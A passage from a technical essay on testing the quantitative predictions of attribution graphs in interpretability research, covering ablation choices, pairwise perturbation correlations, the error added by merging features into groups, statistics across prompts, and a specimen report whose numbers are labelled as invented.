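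Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with those from a similar sentence with different names removes information about the names but leaves general grammar, so the circuit only has to handle the names. Replacing them with zeros also removes the grammar, and the same circuit may then fail because it was never meant to supply grammar.

A result such as "merging adds 15 points" is therefore incomplete without the list of ablation choices. The merged and unmerged graphs undergo the same ablation, so some of its side effects cancel in the difference, but perhaps not all. The simplest check is to repeat the test with at least one other replacement value and one other strength.

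Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend testing a range of strengths for a similar reason. They corrupted GPT-2 small's inputs with random noise at nine strengths between 0.01 and 5 and extracted circuits at each one. The overlap between circuits was least consistent at a strength of about 0.2, so a researcher who used only that value would have got unusually unstable results.

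Writing the choices down beforehand also stops researchers from picking the setting with the largest effect afterwards, as Ameisen and colleagues did with layer ranges.

### The pairwise perturbation test

The closest existing test of a graph's quantitative predictions works on pairs of nodes. It compares the influence the graph predicts one feature will have on another with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original network.

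To get the predicted influence, one takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table, the influence over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if feature $a$ supplies 60% of the input to $b$, $b$ supplies 50% of the input to $c$, and $a$ also supplies 10% of the input to $c$ directly, then the influence of $a$ on $c$ is $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.4$.

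Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, give the most detailed results. They built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text in four steps and processes text and image in separate streams. Each graph explains one target feature. For each of 86 graphs, they did the following:

1. They chose the 30 features with the most total influence on other features.
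2. They ablated one of the 30 in the original model, at a single position, and measured how much the input to each of the other 29 changed.
3. They repeated this for all 30, which gives 870 ordered pairs, and correlated the predicted influence with the size of the measured change.

| Correlation across pairs | Image targets (51 graphs) | Text targets (35 graphs) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank (Spearman), mean | 0.68 | 0.55 |
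| Rank (Spearman), lowest to highest | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.32 to 0.73 |
| Linear (Pearson), mean | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Linear (Pearson), lowest to highest | 0.61 to 0.91 | 0.37 to 0.93 |

The linear correlations are higher because a few pairs with large effects dominate them, and the graphs predict those pairs well. When the predicted influence is small or medium, pairs with the same prediction can have real effects that differ by a factor of ten or more, which lowers the rank correlation.

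Ameisen and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts in a similar test on a language model. They ablated every feature in the graph instead of the top 30, held the MLP outputs fixed over three layers, and divided each effect by the target's original activation. The two tests differ too much for a comparison of 0.72 and 0.68 to show which graphs are better.

These correlations are encouraging, but with a linear correlation of 0.77, even the best straight line through a graph's own results leaves $1 - 0.77^2$, or 41%, of the variance unpredicted. The test also ignores signs, so a graph could predict the wrong sign for every effect and still score well. Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so at most half of the 870 pairs can have any effect. Mazur and colleagues drop the pairs with neither a predicted nor a measured effect.

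They also point out that the 86 targets come from their case studies and aren't an independent sample.

One comparison in their results supports measuring effects instead of coverage. In the pruned graphs, features account for 84% of the quantity that the graph explains for text targets and 46% for image targets, yet the text graphs have the lower rank correlation. The two figures come from different stages of graph construction, so this isn't a clean test, but it doesn't support the idea that graphs with better coverage predict interventions better.

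### Testing groups instead of single features

Mazur and colleagues came close to measuring the error from merging. After building each graph, they merged each feature's nodes across positions into one node, and did the same for error and input nodes. This reduced a typical image graph from about 10,000 nodes to 900. They note that the merge preserves total attribution but can hide effects that cancel between positions. They don't think this is a serious problem for their targets, but they ran the perturbation test only before the merge. They could have measured the loss by repeating the test after the merge with the same ablations.

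For supernodes, the test needs three changes.

**Signed predictions in real units.** The influence table $B$ contains only positive shares, so it can't predict that a logit will fall by 2. The original signed edges can. Dividing an edge by its source's activation gives the change in the target per unit change in the source. Multiplying these numbers along a path and adding up the paths gives a total, $P_{s \to t}$. If a researcher zeroes a group $S$ whose members have activations $a_s$, the predicted change in $t$ is

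$$\hat{\Delta}_t = -\sum_{s \in S} a_s\, P_{s \to t}$$

This holds as long as the same features stay active and the attention patterns and normalisation factors don't change. The grouped graph's edges need to be in the same units, rather than the usual shares of a node's input.

The paths in $P_{s \to t}$ must avoid the other members of $S$ to prevent double counting, because the intervention holds those members at zero too. Suppose $a$ activates $b$, and only $b$ acts on the output directly, raising it by 1. Zeroing either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does zeroing both. Adding the separate predictions for $a$ and $b$ would give a drop of 2. That error would look like an interaction between the two features, even though the example is linear.

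The ungrouped graph predicts a change for every member of a target group, while the grouped graph predicts one change for the group's summary. To compare the two, the report must apply the same summary to the ungrouped predictions. But if the summary discards something important, the comparison can't detect the loss, because that information is missing from both predictions. The main comparison should therefore be at the network's output, with the downstream groups as a secondary result.

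The distance between the intervention and the measurement also matters. Ameisen and colleagues explain that if attention is frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm the direct edges from a feature, because those edges follow from fixed linear weights. The informative predictions are about indirect effects, so a test that includes many direct neighbours will make both graphs look better than they are.

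Eight groups form 56 ordered pairs, but testing them takes only eight runs per prompt for each type of intervention, because each run shows how changing one group affects all the others. Scaling each group by half, copying in its values from another prompt, and changing its members while holding the summary fixed takes 24 runs per prompt. Including all three is important because scaling alone can't reveal a bad summary.

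### How much results vary

An average score can hide errors on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues describe a common score, the percentage of the full network's logit difference that the circuit recovers. If a circuit recovers 150% on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half, the average is 100%, although the circuit doesn't match the full network on any prompt. Squared errors don't cancel like this, but a handful of prompts can still account for most of their average. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit for choosing between two names failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

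Even without such failures, effects vary a lot between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on many prompts for the same task. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The standard deviation of the effect across prompts gives a rough idea of how many prompts a test needs. If it is half the mean, the average over 25 prompts has a standard error of about 10% of the mean. If it equals the mean, the same precision takes 100 prompts. A test on one or two prompts, as in many case studies of supernodes, gives little information about the typical effect.

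The confidence interval should be calculated by resampling whole prompts rather than individual interventions. The 24 interventions on one prompt share the same attribution graph and its errors, so treating them as independent observations would make the interval too narrow. One can draw prompts at random with replacement, recalculate both unpredicted shares and their difference, and repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Because both graphs predict the same measured effects, the interval for the difference is often narrower than the two separate intervals would suggest.

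A report that finds no merging error should also state how large an error the test could have missed. Makou and colleagues do this for their comparison of circuits from rare and common tokens. The smallest accuracy advantage they had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

All of this treats the graph and its groups as fixed, but rebuilding them would give a different result. Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of the same dataset. The overlap between two circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either) averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges. The overlap was higher, about 0.8, with newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts. The researchers attribute the lower figure to limited sample size. Part of the gap may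 arise because resampling with replacement leaves out about a third of the prompts each time.

Circuits with very different members can perform similarly, as the copying circuits did. On one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings of the discovery method. Six gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs, but the overlap of these circuits with a typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1.

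Researchers should repeat the whole procedure, from building the graph to forming the groups, and report the merging error for each repeat. How often two features end up in the same group is also worth reporting, because memberships can vary even when the merging error doesn't. In that case, the predictions are safe to use, but claims about what a particular group contains are not. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. The equivalent for groups would be to merge two features only if they end up together in most repeats.

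### Which groupings to compare

Three comparisons help readers judge whether 35% is good or bad.

The ungrouped graph, with exactly the same components, shows how much error existed before the merge.

Comparing the proposed groups with random ones tests whether the boundaries between groups matter. Shuffling features between groups within each layer produces random groups that keep the original number of features from each layer. These groups have to use the same features as the supernodes, unlike the random controls in swap experiments, because otherwise the components would change along with the grouping. A hundred shuffles give a range of results to compare with the result for the proposed groups. If the proposed groups do no better than most shuffles, their names and boundaries add nothing to the predictions.

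The coarsest grouping puts every component in one group. Measuring the error for this grouping and for several finer ones gives a curve of error against the number of groups.

The curve needs no further runs of the network. Researchers define each intervention by the new values of individual components, so the measured effects are the same for every grouping, and only the summaries in each grouped graph have to be recalculated from those values. The interventions should stay fixed along the curve, because a single-group graph that only had to predict what happens when everything changes together could easily look better than a graph with eight groups.

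### A specimen report

**All numbers and findings in this specimen are invented.**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network and task | A language model with 2 billion parameters; name the capital of the state that contains a given city |
| Components | 456 transcoder features in 8 groups; the summary is the sum of the members' contributions to the output |
| Prompts | 120, none of them used to form the groups |
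| Interventions | 3 per group and prompt, 2,880 in total, at all token positions; attention recomputed |
| Output measure | Change in the correct answer's lead over the next most likely answer |
| Spread of measured effects | Standard deviation of 1.0 logits |
| Unpredicted share | Ungrouped 24%, grouped 33% |
| Added by merging | 9 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 12, resampling prompts) |
| Smallest added error the test would usually detect | About 4 points |
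| Added error per prompt | Median 4 points, 95th percentile 31, worst 64; merging reduced the error on 28 prompts |
| Correct prediction of the top answer | Ungrouped 88%, grouped 81%, always predicting no change 69% |
| Ten repeats with new graphs and groups | Merging added 7 to 13 points |
| Groups set to zero instead of halved | Added error for this type rises from 1 point to 4 |

The next table splits the error by type of intervention. Each figure is the mean squared error divided by the variance of all measured effects, so the last row is the average of the first three.

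| Intervention | Ungrouped | Grouped | Added by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the whole group | 20% | 21% | 1 point |
| Copy the group from another prompt | 24% | 30% | 6 points |
| Change the members, keep the summary | 28% | 48% | 20 points |
| All | 24% | 33% | 9 points |

The error curve uses the same 2,880 measured effects throughout.

| Number of groups | Proposed method | Random groups (mean of 100 shuffles) |
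|---|---|---|
| 456 (ungrouped) | 24% | 24% |
| 64 | 25% | 33% |
| 16 | 28% | 54% |
| 8 | 33% | 68% |
| 4 | 57% | 79% |
| 1 | 91% | 91% |

The graph with eight groups predicts the effect of weakening a whole group almost as well as the ungrouped graph does. It is unreliable when the balance between a group's members changes, and most of the added error comes from the "state" group. The five worst prompts all concern Indiana or Oklahoma, whose capitals contain the name of the state. On these prompts, some members of the "state" group also promote the answer directly, and summing the group hides this difference between members. Splitting the "state" group in two lowers the unpredicted share from 33% to 29%. With four groups, the method merges the state with its capital, and the error rises sharply.
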